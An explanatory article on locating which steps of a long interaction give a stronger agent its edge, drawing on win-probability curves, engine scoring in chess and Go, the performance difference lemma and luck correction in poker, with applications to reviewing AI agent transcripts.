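# Finding Where in a Long Interaction a Stronger Agent Gains Its Edge

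## What it means to gain an edge at a particular step

When a stronger player beats a weaker one, the advantage comes from only some of the moves. In chess, the weaker player may play as well as the stronger one would have for much of the game, then make a single bad retreat that largely decides the result. Game analysts locate such moves by scoring each move against a very strong program, tracking the chance of winning from move to move, or returning to an earlier position, changing one choice and playing the game out again.

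Researchers now apply the same methods to AI agents, meaning language models that carry out a task by issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A transcript is the full record of an agent's run. A step is a single choice: a move in a game, an action in a transcript, or a sentence or token (a word or part of a word) in a model's reasoning. If one agent finishes a task that a weaker agent fails, researchers can ask, as a chess analyst would, at which steps the difference arose.

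People who oversee AI agents want to know which steps give an agent its edge because they can no longer read everything it does. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. It made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents and generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work. A final score doesn't show the abandoned strategies and recoveries along the way, and reviewers don't get more time as transcripts get longer. The steps that matter also don't always look important. Dropping incomplete records from a dataset can look like routine cleanup, but it can change which population an analysis describes, as *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

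### Value, and who plays on

To call a step a gain or a loss, an analyst must compare the value of the situation before the step with the value of the situation after it. The value is the probability of eventual success, given the history so far and a stated continuation policy. A policy is any way of choosing steps, whether a person's, a chess program's or a language model's. The continuation policy is the one the analyst assumes will be used from this point on.

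$$v_t = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{history up to step } t,\ \text{continuation policy})$$

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) gives a practical way to measure the value of a given point in a run. The same policy finishes the task many times from that point, and the value is the fraction of these continuations, called rollouts, that succeed. This fraction depends on the policy and the task, and it may differ greatly from the agent's stated confidence. A harmful action lowers the value during a run, and a useful discovery raises it.

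Baseball has used the idea for years. In Major League Baseball's glossary, *Win Expectancy (WE)* is a team's chance of winning, estimated from how past teams did in comparable situations. The continuation policy is therefore roughly an average past team, which may be better or worse than the one on the field. The entry on *Win Probability Added (WPA)* gives an example from May 2015. Josh Donaldson came to bat for the Toronto Blue Jays in the last inning with his team two runs behind, two runners on base and nobody out. Toronto's chance of winning was 43%. Donaldson hit a home run that won the game, raising that chance to 100%, so his WPA for that turn at bat was 0.57.

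How much visibly happens at a step is a poor guide to how much the value changes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on household chores in a text simulation. Opening a cabinet there may print a long list of objects that are irrelevant to the goal, leaving the chance of success unchanged. Heating a mug may print only a short confirmation, even though the task may require it.

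### How the changes add up

Plotting the value at each successive step gives a win-probability curve. The changes from one step to the next sum to the final value minus the starting value, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once.

$$(v_1 - v_0) + (v_2 - v_1) + \dots + (v_T - v_{T-1}) = v_T - v_0$$

In an invented example, two players alternate moves, starting with the stronger one, whose win probability runs 0.50, 0.49, 0.53, 0.53, 0.75, 0.72, 0.80.

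| Move | Who moves | Stronger player's chance before | After | Mover's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stronger | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Weaker | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Stronger | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Weaker | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 5 | Stronger | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 6 | Weaker | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The weaker player's losses total 0.34 and the stronger player's total 0.04. The difference, 0.30, equals the change from 0.50 to 0.80. The three pairs of moves contribute 0.03, 0.22 and 0.05 to it, so nearly three quarters of the edge arose in the second pair, all of it on the weaker player's move.

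The last column shows the per-move loss, which is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice the player made, both scored by the same judge. (In chess the judge is normally an engine, which may score in fractions of a pawn instead of probabilities.) Nobody in the table improves their own chances by moving, because we assume an ideally consistent judge that values a position exactly as much as the best move in it. A player can therefore do no better than lose nothing, and the stronger player's whole edge is the opponent's losses minus the stronger player's own.

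This makes the scoring slightly unfair to a player who sets difficult problems. The move that sets the problem scores zero at best, and its benefit is recorded one move later as another player's mistake. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, seems to have found a case of this among grandmasters. Bobby Fischer's moves lost an average of 0.75 points a game, compared with 0.66 for Magnus Carlsen's, where a win is worth one point. The two were level on a score that also counts results. Ismail attributes this to Fischer's moves drawing more errors from opponents.

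Real judges are not consistent. An engine may score a move differently before and after it is played, because afterwards it can look one move deeper. Ismail proves that with a consistent judge, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the difference between the players, apart from the result itself, depends only on the evaluations of the first and last positions. But no engine with finite computing power can be consistent in every game. This inconsistency shows up in Ismail's data on games between engines, where the best version of Stockfish, the leading chess engine, had an average loss of *minus* 0.29 a game. A negative loss should be impossible if loss measures distance from the best move. Ismail takes it as a sign that the player was stronger than the engine doing the scoring. An overseer weaker than the agent should expect the same problem.

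Consistency also doesn't make a judge good. A judge that scored every chess position as a win for White would be perfectly consistent, as Ismail notes, but useless. The sum works out for any list of numbers, so it is no evidence that the judge's values are right.

### This run, or on average

People who ask where the stronger agent gained its edge may want to know which step decided a particular run, or at which kinds of step the stronger agent is better on average. These two questions can have different answers.

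Philosophers similarly distinguish claims about token causation, which concern particular events such as one famine or one car crash, from claims about what causes what in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* illustrates the general kind with novocaine's effect on sensation, as distinct from what any one patient felt.

In a single run, a step is decisive if changing it would have changed the outcome, or changed the outcome's probability by at least a stated amount. In the example above, move 4 is the only decisive step at a threshold of 0.20, but move 6 also qualifies at 0.05. These results hold only under the judge's continuation policy. If the weaker player had found the best fourth move, the judge's estimate would have stayed at 0.53, but the actual player would still have had to make the sixth move and might have made a worse one.

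Finding where a stronger agent gains its edge on average requires many runs and some way of sorting steps into kinds. A chess player may be stronger mainly because of better endgames, but still win a particular game because the opponent blundered in the opening. The curve for that game would show the blunder but not the player's advantage in endgames.

Baseball writers have argued over this. A home run earns far more win probability in a close game than in a rout, although the batter did the same thing both times. That is surely right as an account of one game, since the home run in the rout changed nothing, but it looks odd as a measure of how good the batter is. FanGraphs' *I Think Win Probability Added Is a Neat Statistic* records that plenty of readers and analysts dismiss summed changes in win probability as storytelling, then defends giving them some weight in judging players. The critics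 have the stronger case if the aim is to predict what a batter will do next year. But an overseer trying to find out what happened in one transcript mostly wants this sort of storytelling.

### The same step in stronger and weaker hands

Because value depends on the continuation policy, the same step can be worth a great deal when one agent continues from it and nothing when another does. In *$V_0$*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, the problem of finding the minimum distance from $z$ to $1+i$ when $z - 4/z$ is purely imaginary. Both models began with the same correct algebra and found that $z$ lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The larger model then noticed that $1+i$ is inside the circle, measured along the radius, and got $2-\sqrt{2}$. The smaller model could not determine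 whether the point was inside or outside, switched to trigonometry and got lost. Zhang and colleagues put the value of the shared halfway point at about 1 for the larger model and about 0 for the smaller. These figures come from one problem and are more illustration than measurement, but they clearly differ because only the larger model could do the geometry that remained after the algebra.

Human chess shows a much fainter version of the effect. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates as level and that people had reached 16.1 million times on the website Lichess. Even after adjusting for the players' ratings, results from a given position tilted toward one side, typically by only about two percentage points. The tilt was stable for each position, since the tilt in one set of accounts predicted the tilt in a separate set. People choose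 their openings, so some of the tilt may come from the players who steer for a position rather than from the position itself.

A stronger player's moves can do harm when a weaker player has to follow them up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess between teams of two programs, where a coin flip before every move decided whether the strong or the weak partner would play it. The weak partner on both teams was Maia, trained to imitate modest amateurs. One team's strong partner was the superhuman engine Leela. The other's was a program that looked two half-moves ahead and allowed for the chance that Maia would be moving. This program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess but about 66% in the team game. Judged by per-move loss alone, Leela was the better partner, because its own moves lost an average of 1.16 percentage points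 of win probability and the program's lost 1.37. But the Maia paired with Leela lost 4.21 points a move, while the Maia paired with the program lost 3.37, because the program was making its partner's positions easier and the opposing Maia's harder.

The strongest available continuation policy can be a poor choice for identifying which steps matter. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reward a model for each useful step in a mathematical solution, with usefulness measured as the change in the chance of a correct answer. If a very capable model finishes the solution, it succeeds from nearly anywhere, so a real insight and a pointless restatement of the question both score about zero. Scores are also about zero with a very weak model, because it fails from nearly anywhere. Policies of intermediate strength separate the steps best. In the paper's experiments,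 a policy somewhat weaker than the model in training could still sort that model's steps well enough to improve it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to oversee an agent stronger than themselves.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for crediting individual steps, stresses that changing the continuation policy, or the action used for comparison, changes the quantity being defined. Two analysts who make different choices may therefore disagree about what a step was worth and both be right.

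### Tasks without an opponent

When an agent repairs a program or searches the web, its edge over a weaker agent is the difference between what the two would achieve from the same point. A chess player's edge depends partly on the opponent's errors, but these tasks have no opponent.

That gap also splits into steps. Let the stronger agent, S, carry out the task. At each step compare two chances of success: the chance if S's action stands and the weaker agent, W, finishes the job, and the chance if W takes over before the action. The difference is the advantage of S's action under W's continuation, written $A^W$. Averaged over many runs of S, these advantages add up to the whole gap at the start:

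$$v^S_0 - v^W_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs of S}}\Big[\sum_t A^W(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action S takes there. This is the performance difference lemma, usually credited to Kakade and Langford. The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) is the same cancellation as before. Each advantage is, on average, W's value after the step minus W's value before it. The middle terms drop out and leave the result of the run minus W's value at the start, and the average result of S's runs is simply S's value.

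*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states the lemma the other way round, with one agent's path and the *other* agent's continuation values changing places. The total is the same. The shares of the individual steps need not be, as a made-up task with two steps shows. First the agent picks a plan, then it carries the plan out. The chances of success are:

| Plan | W carries it out | S carries it out |
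|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Simple | 0.4 | 0.5 |

S always picks the ambitious plan and succeeds 90% of the time, while W always picks the simple one and succeeds 40% of the time, so the gap is 0.5. Along S's path, with W as the continuation policy, picking the ambitious plan lowers W's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.2, and S's execution then adds 0.7. Along W's path, with S as the continuation policy, picking the simple plan lowers S's chance from 0.9 to 0.5, and W's execution loses another 0.1. Both calculations account for the full gap of 0.5, but S's choice of plan is a mistake that its execution made up for in the first and the source of most of its advantage in the second.

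Solo tasks bring two practical complications that chess does not have. First, the value can change because of the environment rather than the agent's choice, since a search may or may not turn up the right page. Gao and colleagues therefore define an action's advantage as the *expected* change in value, averaged over what the environment might return. Second, it is harder to return to the same point in a task than to a chess position. Zhang's survey warns that feeding a transcript back into a model does not restore the files, web pages and running programs the agent was working with, so two agents that start from the same text may not start from the same state.

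## Scoring every move against an engine in chess and Go

Chess and Go avoid both complications of solo tasks. Neither game has chance events between moves, unlike poker, where cards are dealt, and anyone can set up an earlier position exactly. Programs far stronger than any human can score every move from that position. If per-move loss can show where an edge arose, it should do so in these games.

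### From pawns to winning chances

A chess engine tries the legal moves in a position, then the replies, then the replies to those, down to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. Depth is counted in plies, each a single move by one side. Scores are in pawns, with a knight worth about three, and 0.00 means even chances. The engine searches one ply deeper each round and revises its scores. In *depth of satisficing* (2015), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan notes that the search often reaches 20 plies or more, by which point most scores have settled.

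A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, define the centipawn loss of a move $m$ as

$$\text{CPL}_m = \text{Eval}(s^*) - \text{Eval}(s_m)$$

where $s^*$ is the position after the engine's best move and $s_m$ the position after the move the player made. If the best move leads to +0.50 and the player's move to −0.30, the loss is 80 centipawns. Averaging over a player's moves gives the familiar "average centipawn loss" of a game.

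Losing a centipawn matters more in some positions than in others. According to Lichess, the free chess website, losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in a level position but hardly matters in a game already won. A player who is a rook and a bishop ahead and gives back the bishop will still win. Average centipawn loss gives that mistake the same weight as an equally large one that loses an even game, so it can place the decisive step in a part of the game where the result was already settled.

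Lichess therefore converts each evaluation $c$, in centipawns, to a winning chance before comparing moves. Its formula simplifies to

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Here is what the same loss of 300 centipawns costs from four starting points:

| Evaluation before | After | Win% before | Win% after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
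| 0.00 | −3.00 | 50.0 | 24.9 | 25.1 |
| +4.00 | +1.00 | 81.3 | 59.1 | 22.2 |
| +7.00 | +4.00 | 92.9 | 81.3 | 11.6 |
| +10.00 | +7.00 | 97.5 | 92.9 | 4.6 |

Regan's *London Calling* (2018) lists loss in expected result as one way to score a move. In its example, a mistake that would halve a player's chances in a balanced position might only cut them from 90% to 85% when the player is well ahead.

Lichess labels a move an "inaccuracy", "mistake" or "blunder" if it loses enough Win%. The cut-offs seem to be 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, rather than the 10, 20 and 30 that people often give. The site's code, which a poster copied into the forum thread *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, uses the numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Because that scale is two units long, 0.1 equals 5 points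 of Win%. Worked examples in another thread, *Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights*, are consistent with these cut-offs. In one, a move that let the opponent's advantage grow from 0.81 to 2.84 lost about 17 points, and Lichess called it a blunder. In the table above, the first two losses would be blunders, the third would be a mistake, and the last would get no label.

The misreading also appears in research on language models. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play chess, mostly against an opponent that moved at random, and scored their moves with Stockfish. It defines a blunder as a loss of 30 points of Win% and cites Lichess for the definition, but this threshold is twice the one Lichess uses. Even with the stricter threshold, GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves. The reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort.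 These rates probably make the better player look stronger than it is, because any competent player is soon far ahead of a random opponent, and a player at 98% has to make a terrible move to lose 30 points. The rates are also averages over whole games, so they show that the models differ but not where in a game the difference arises.

The conversion also brings in a continuation policy, an assumption about how both sides will play from that position on. An engine evaluates a position as if both sides will keep playing like the engine. The curve converts that evaluation into expected results between people, and these depend on whose games the analyst fits it to. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the developer who fitted the site's curve, used 75,000 data points from games between players rated at least 2300. (Chess ratings follow the Elo system, in which a player rated 200 points above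 an opponent should score about 76%.) Regan's course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), fit a similar curve to more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000. Grandmasters turn advantages into wins more reliably than either group, and *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* argues that the Lichess curve understates their chances in slow games. The same move can therefore be scored as a larger or smaller loss depending on whose games the analyst used.

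### Thirty moves at the start of a Go game

Modern Go programs give a winning probability directly, so no conversion is needed. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) used one to measure how professionals' play changed once they could study with a superhuman program. The first such program open to the public was Leela, after a February 2017 update that adopted the methods of AlphaGo. AlphaGo, a DeepMind system, had beaten Lee Sedol the year before. Choi and colleagues used a later program, Leela Zero, to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. The computation took about three months.

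Each player makes 15 of those 30 moves. For each one, the researchers took the winning probability after the move played and subtracted the probability after the program's preferred move. A player's score for the game is the average:

$$\text{Move quality} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{n=1}^{15}\left(p_n^{\text{played}} - p_n^{\text{best}}\right)$$

Before Leela's release, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points on average, or 30.5%, and eventually by as much as 1.3 points. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a much weaker program, had produced no such improvement. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was high, improved more than players in Japan.

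A loss of 2.47 points per move adds up to 37 points of winning probability over 15 moves. Both players were losing points at about this rate, so most of the loss cancelled out. Little of it came from large mistakes. Over the whole period, a player made a move that lowered the winning probability by 10 points or more only about once in eight games, and the largest single drop in a game averaged 5.7 points. The stronger player's edge in a professional Go opening must therefore usually be small on each move and spread over many moves, with no single decisive move.

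Choi and colleagues extended the analysis 30 moves at a time, up to move 180, to see where in the game the learning showed. They report the breakdown for a narrower effect, the *extra* improvement of players below the median age over older ones. This averaged 0.203 points a move over moves 1–30 and 0.050 over moves 1–180. Each player makes half the moves, so the extra gain totals about 3 points over the first 30 moves and about 4.5 over the first 180. Roughly two thirds of it therefore came in the first 30 moves, though the figure is approximate because some games end before move 180. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of a nearly empty board, which has more possibilities than anyone can assess and where players had relied on convention.

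Better openings explain only part of why the younger players won more. Their winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% before the release to 58.5% after it. In a regression that controls for other differences, the increase was 2.4 percentage points. Choi and colleagues estimate that move quality accounts for about 19% of that effect. The rest must have come from later in the game or from something the average doesn't capture.

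Memorization could account for some of the improvement. Players who have learned a program's opening by heart will lose nothing on those moves, even if they haven't become better at Go. Consistent with this, the younger players' extra tendency to match the program was strongest for its first choice, at 3.1 percentage points, and weaker for its top five, at 1.8.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested the suspicion on a larger scale. They scored 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality barely rose for 66 years, then climbed steeply after AlphaGo. About 60% of the moves differed from the program's choice, and these improved too, which copying can't explain. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99%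 of games had reached a sequence of moves never played before. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent left the program's preferred line, when a memorized sequence would no longer help. Memorization may still explain part of the gain, particularly in the first 20 moves, but evidently not all of it.

Chess researchers often exclude prepared openings. Ismail describes a study of online tournaments that dropped the first 15 moves of every game because top players prepare them in advance. This makes sense for measuring how well people think during a game, but it would be a mistake when asking how a particular game was won, since good preparation can decide the result.

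### Opening, middlegame or endgame

Chess players often argue about whether stronger players owe more to their openings, their middlegames or their endgames. It is hard to find published studies that divide the gap between, say, a 2000-rated player and a 2400-rated player among the three phases, even though the games and the engines are free.

The method is simple enough for amateurs to use on their own games. A poster in *Relative Accuracy in Chess Insights* evaluates the position at the end of each phase, converts the evaluations to Win% and takes the differences. In one 25-move game, White started at 52%, left the opening at 47%, left the middlegame at 86% and finished at 5%. White gained nearly 40 points in the middlegame and lost about 80 in the ending. This takes only four evaluations a game, but each difference is a net figure, so a phase in which both players played perfectly looks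 the same as one in which they made equally bad mistakes.

The answer can also depend on the units. The same thread quotes the chess writer Nate Solon, who expected a decline over the course of Solon's own games. The raw pawn scores showed none. A decline appeared when the scores were converted to winning chances, although Solon thought it was neither large nor obvious. One person's games are weak evidence about chess players in general, but they do show that an analyst who hasn't settled on a scale may not be able to say in which phase a player is weakest.

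### Champions scored by a weaker program

The Go studies scored moves with engines much stronger than the players. An overseer of AI agents may be weaker than the agents it evaluates, and an early chess study tested a similar case. In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko of the University of Ljubljana used the open-source engine Crafty to score the moves of 14 world champions, from Steinitz to Kramnik, in title matches. Crafty was rated about 2620, which is grandmaster strength but below many of the champions. Their analysis ranked José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, first. Readers objected that such a weak program could not judge such strong players.

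*Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes how Guid and Bratko tested whether an engine must be stronger than the players it ranks. They first weakened the engine Crafty by limiting its search to each depth from 2 to 12 plies. Players with similar scores sometimes changed places, but players with clearly different scores did not. Capablanca always ranked ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of search depth and random 500-position sample. Guid and Bratko then tried three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, and added more than 20,000 positions from other champions for comparison. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz stayed in the same order at every depth with every engine. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) conclude that an engine need not be stronger than the players to rank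 them sensibly.

Guid and Bratko had ten programs search to 12 plies from the position after White's 12th move in a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca in St Petersburg. The programs' scores ranged from −0.35 to +0.20, and two versions of the same program, Deep Shredder, gave −0.35 and 0.00. On the Lichess curve (fitted to a different engine, so only a rough guide), the extremes correspond to 46.8% and 51.8%, a difference of 5 points, which is about the size of an inaccuracy.

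These results are compatible because of how errors behave when an analyst subtracts and averages. Per-move loss is the difference between two scores from the same judge, so a judge that is too fond of White's pawn structure will overrate both the best move and the move played, and much of the error will cancel. Whatever error remains shrinks as moves accumulate. If it has a typical size of $\sigma$ on one move and is independent from move to move, then its typical size in an average over $n$ moves is

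$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a weak judge is typically wrong by 0.30 pawns about the loss on a single move. Averaging over 900 moves reduces the error to 0.01 pawns, which is small enough to separate players who differ by a few hundredths, but the judge's error on each move is still typically 0.30 pawns.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that favors one player throughout. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov ahead of Garry Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov ahead at almost every depth. Bobby Fischer came out significantly better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. Guid and Bratko suspect that an engine may favor players whose style resembles its own, though only to a limited extent. The size of the scores also varied greatly between engines, so the scores can rank players but don't measure how many pawns a player actually gave away. Guid and Bratko had to correct some readers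 who took Kasparov's score to mean that Crafty could be expected to win a pawn from him every eight moves.

A judge weaker than the agent can be right about who is better over thousands of steps and still be unreliable about which step mattered. Even a strong judge's score for one move is limited evidence about the player. Zhou and colleagues, who use centipawn loss to correct players' ratings after each game, warn that individual moves are noisy and depend heavily on the position. Their system updates ratings from the game's result as usual, and adjusts them further based on the moves only when the evidence from a run of moves reaches a threshold.

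Another reason that picking out bad moves is harder than ranking players is that most moves are fine. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked language models to explain chess moves and checked their verdicts against Stockfish. Of the 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 224 were good, so a commentator who praised every move would be right 84.5% of the time and find no mistakes. The researchers therefore used a measure that rewards only detecting bad moves. By that measure, models without an engine, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, could not reliably tell sound moves from mistakes. They did much better when they could consult Stockfish. Language models that judge agent transcripts face the same imbalance whenever most steps in a run are harmless.

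### Easy positions and hard ones

Capablanca ranked first, but Guid and Bratko note that he preferred simple positions, which offer fewer chances to make mistakes. A low average loss may therefore partly reflect the positions a player gets into. Lichess gives its users the same warning. An engine can assess whether a move is sound but not how hard it was to find. Long one-sided or drawn endings also raise a player's accuracy. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, a 2026 blog post, gives an example from a drawn game between Matthias Blübaum and Javokhir Sindarov. Removing everything from move 33 onwards lowers Sindarov's accuracy from 94.3 to 90.6 by the Lichess formula, and from 73.2 to 26.7 on the post's own scale, which ranks a game against other grandmaster games.

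Regan's work on "intrinsic ratings", which infer a player's strength from the moves instead of the results, offers one way to adjust. As Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, recounts, the builders of early chess machines had few chances to play strong humans and needed to forecast how their machines would rate on the human scale. A simple version of the model gives each legal move $i$ a probability that depends on its loss $\delta_i$:

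$$p_i = \frac{e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}}{\sum_j e^{-(\delta_j/s)^c}}$$

The number $s$ measures how readily the player notices small differences between moves (a smaller $s$ is better), and $c$ measures how consistently the player avoids large losses. The analyst finds the values that best fit a player's moves and compares them with the values typical of each rating.

The model also predicts how much a given player should lose in a given position, by weighting each move's loss by its probability. For example, a hypothetical player with $s = 0.2$ pawns and $c = 1$ has an expected loss of practically zero when one move is good and the two alternatives each lose a piece, worth three pawns. If the alternatives lose 0.2 and 0.3 pawns, the expected loss is about 0.09 pawns. An analyst can then compare actual losses with these expectations, and a player who only ever reached positions of the first kind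 would get little credit for avoiding errors. But this version of the formula measures how much worse the alternatives are, not how hard the best move is to find. It would treat a quiet move that wins by force 15 plies later as easy, because every other move loses so much by comparison.

In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) collected more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 professional tournament games and had an engine of roughly human strength choose a move in each of the same positions. A far stronger engine then scored both choices. The measure is the difference between the human's loss and the weaker engine's loss in the same position, so players aren't penalized for facing positions that are hard for everyone.

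With difficulty handled this way, the results supported some familiar explanations more than others. Players did worse relative to the engine when short of time, and they showed signs of fatigue as games went on. Players who were ahead underperformed the engine, while players who were behind did better. In complicated positions, players differed from the engine more often, but their choices were not systematically worse. Quick decisions were better on average than slow ones, probably because experience lets strong players recognize many positions immediately.

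The positions that are hard for an engine of human strength are not the same as those that are hard for a human, so the adjustment is only approximate. It can also go too far. If Capablanca steered games into simple positions because his opponents made mistakes in them, that steering was part of his edge, and a method that compares players only within the positions they reached will leave it out.

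### Gains that register late

When a move is played, a judge can credit it only with consequences that fall within its search depth. Suppose White makes a move that wins a piece nine plies later, and the judge searches only six plies. Straight after the move, the search covers plies 1 to 6 and misses the win. Three plies later it covers plies 4 to 9, and the evaluation jumps in White's favor. Because Black moved just before the jump, the win-probability curve will show a blunder by Black, even if Black played the best move available, and no gain at White's move.

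A Lichess user describes nearly this case in the forum thread *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*. White recaptured a rook on move 37, and a deep search confirmed that this was the best move and led to checkmate in seven. The site's quicker analysis scored the resulting position at only +8.6, probably because it had not searched far enough. If Black had then made the best reply, the site would have found the checkmate and marked that reply as a mistake.

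An engine's evaluations often drift even when both players play perfectly, because the engine searches one ply further into the game after each move. The only remedy in *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* is to search deeper, which could take hours for a single position in openings and early middlegames.

An analyst can avoid part of the problem by scoring the best move and the played move in one search from the same position, instead of comparing evaluations before and after the move. Black's best reply in the example would then correctly show no loss, but White's winning move might still look no better than the alternatives, or even worse if it involved a sacrifice.

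When the judge detects an advantage late, it credits a later move, but the total credit is unchanged because the changes in value still sum to the final value minus the starting value. If the delay is three plies, the credit goes to the wrong move but usually still falls within the right stretch of the game. A weak judge can therefore be more useful for locating a ten-move stretch than a single move. How wide the stretch needs to be depends on how far ahead the judge can search compared with the player. An overseer much weaker than the agent may not recognize a good step until long after the agent has taken it.

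## Separating skill from luck in poker

In poker, unlike in chess and Go, chance also changes the value of a position. A jump in a player's win-probability curve may come from a good decision or a lucky card, and the two look the same on the curve.

Much of the research uses two-player Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each. A player facing a bet can match it, raise it or give up the hand (fold). If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. Researchers measure results in big blinds, usually per hundred hands. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put a strong professional's win rate at about 5 big blinds per hundred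 hands.

### A hand lost on the last card

*A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, by Billings and Kan, describes a hand in which Alfred holds the ace and king of clubs and Betty holds the seven and six of hearts. Alfred's chance of winning starts at 60% and rises to 76% when the flop brings another king. It reaches 91% on the turn, when only four of the 44 unseen cards would give Betty the win. One of them, the four of hearts, comes on the river and gives Betty a straight, so Alfred loses 11 big blinds.

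Alfred's curve drops by far the most at the river card, which is dealt at random. Billings and Kan estimate that Alfred made better decisions than his opponent, by about 1.5 big blinds.

This kind of luck takes a long time to even out. Billings and Kan also ran matches between a program that always calls (matches the bet) and one that always raises. Neither has an edge, yet one of them won a 100,000-hand match by 2.6 big blinds per hundred hands. In another match, one program won 25 big blinds per hundred hands for about 10,000 hands.

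Since 2001, Billings and Kan had used a tool that compares each decision with what the player would have done with all the cards face up, but it predicted future results poorly. In one example, Alfred bets on the river with a hand that beats about 86% of those Betty could hold, and the tool counts the bet as an error because Betty happens to hold a better one. The tool also favors cautious players, who reach the river with middling hands less often. A reviewer who already knows how an agent's transcript ends when reading it may judge the agent's decisions just as unfairly.

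### Subtracting the luck

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, correct the result for luck instead of grading the decisions. (The name stands for "action-informed value assessment tool".) Value here means expected winnings. Whenever a card falls, a judge estimates the value after each card that could have come. The correction is the average of those estimates, weighted by the cards' probabilities, minus the estimate for the card that did come:

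$$k = \sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - u(a_{\text{seen}})$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of outcome $a$ and $u(a)$ is the judge's estimate of the value after it. A lucky card gives a negative correction and an unlucky card a positive one. The analyst adds all the corrections to the final result.

An earlier method, MIVAT, corrected for the luck of the cards. AIVAT also corrects for luck in the decisions of any player whose strategy the analyst knows. Good poker players vary their actions at random, because an opponent could exploit someone who always bluffed or never did. A poker program's strategy gives the exact probability of each action, so whether it bluffs in a particular hand is luck, just as the cards are. The opponent's strategy is usually unknown, so AIVAT makes no correction for the opponent's choices, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains.

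AIVAT also takes account of hands that the program could have held but didn't. The opponent can't see the program's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. The analyst can therefore replace the single observed result with an average over all the possible private hands, weighting each by how likely the program was to reach that point with it. The corrections use similar averages. In full, each one is

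$$k_H = \frac{\sum_{a}\sum_{h \in H}\pi(ha)\,u_h(a)}{\sum_{h\in H}\pi(h)} - \frac{\sum_{h \in H}\pi(ha_O)\,u_h(a_O)}{\sum_{h \in H}\pi(ha_O)}$$

Here $H$ contains one situation $h$ for each hand the program could hold, $ha$ is the situation after outcome $a$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the cards and the program's own choices lead to a given situation. The opponent's probabilities are the same for every $h$ in $H$, so they cancel. The first fraction is the average value before the card or decision, and the second is the average value after $a_O$, the outcome that occurred.

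The corrected total is unbiased, which means that over many hands it averages out to the player's true expected winnings. The outcome the analyst sees is a random draw with probabilities $p(a)$, so on average $u(a_{\text{seen}})$ equals $\sum_a p(a)u(a)$, and the correction averages zero. This holds however poor the judge's estimates are, as long as the analyst fixes them in advance, though poor estimates leave more noise in the results.

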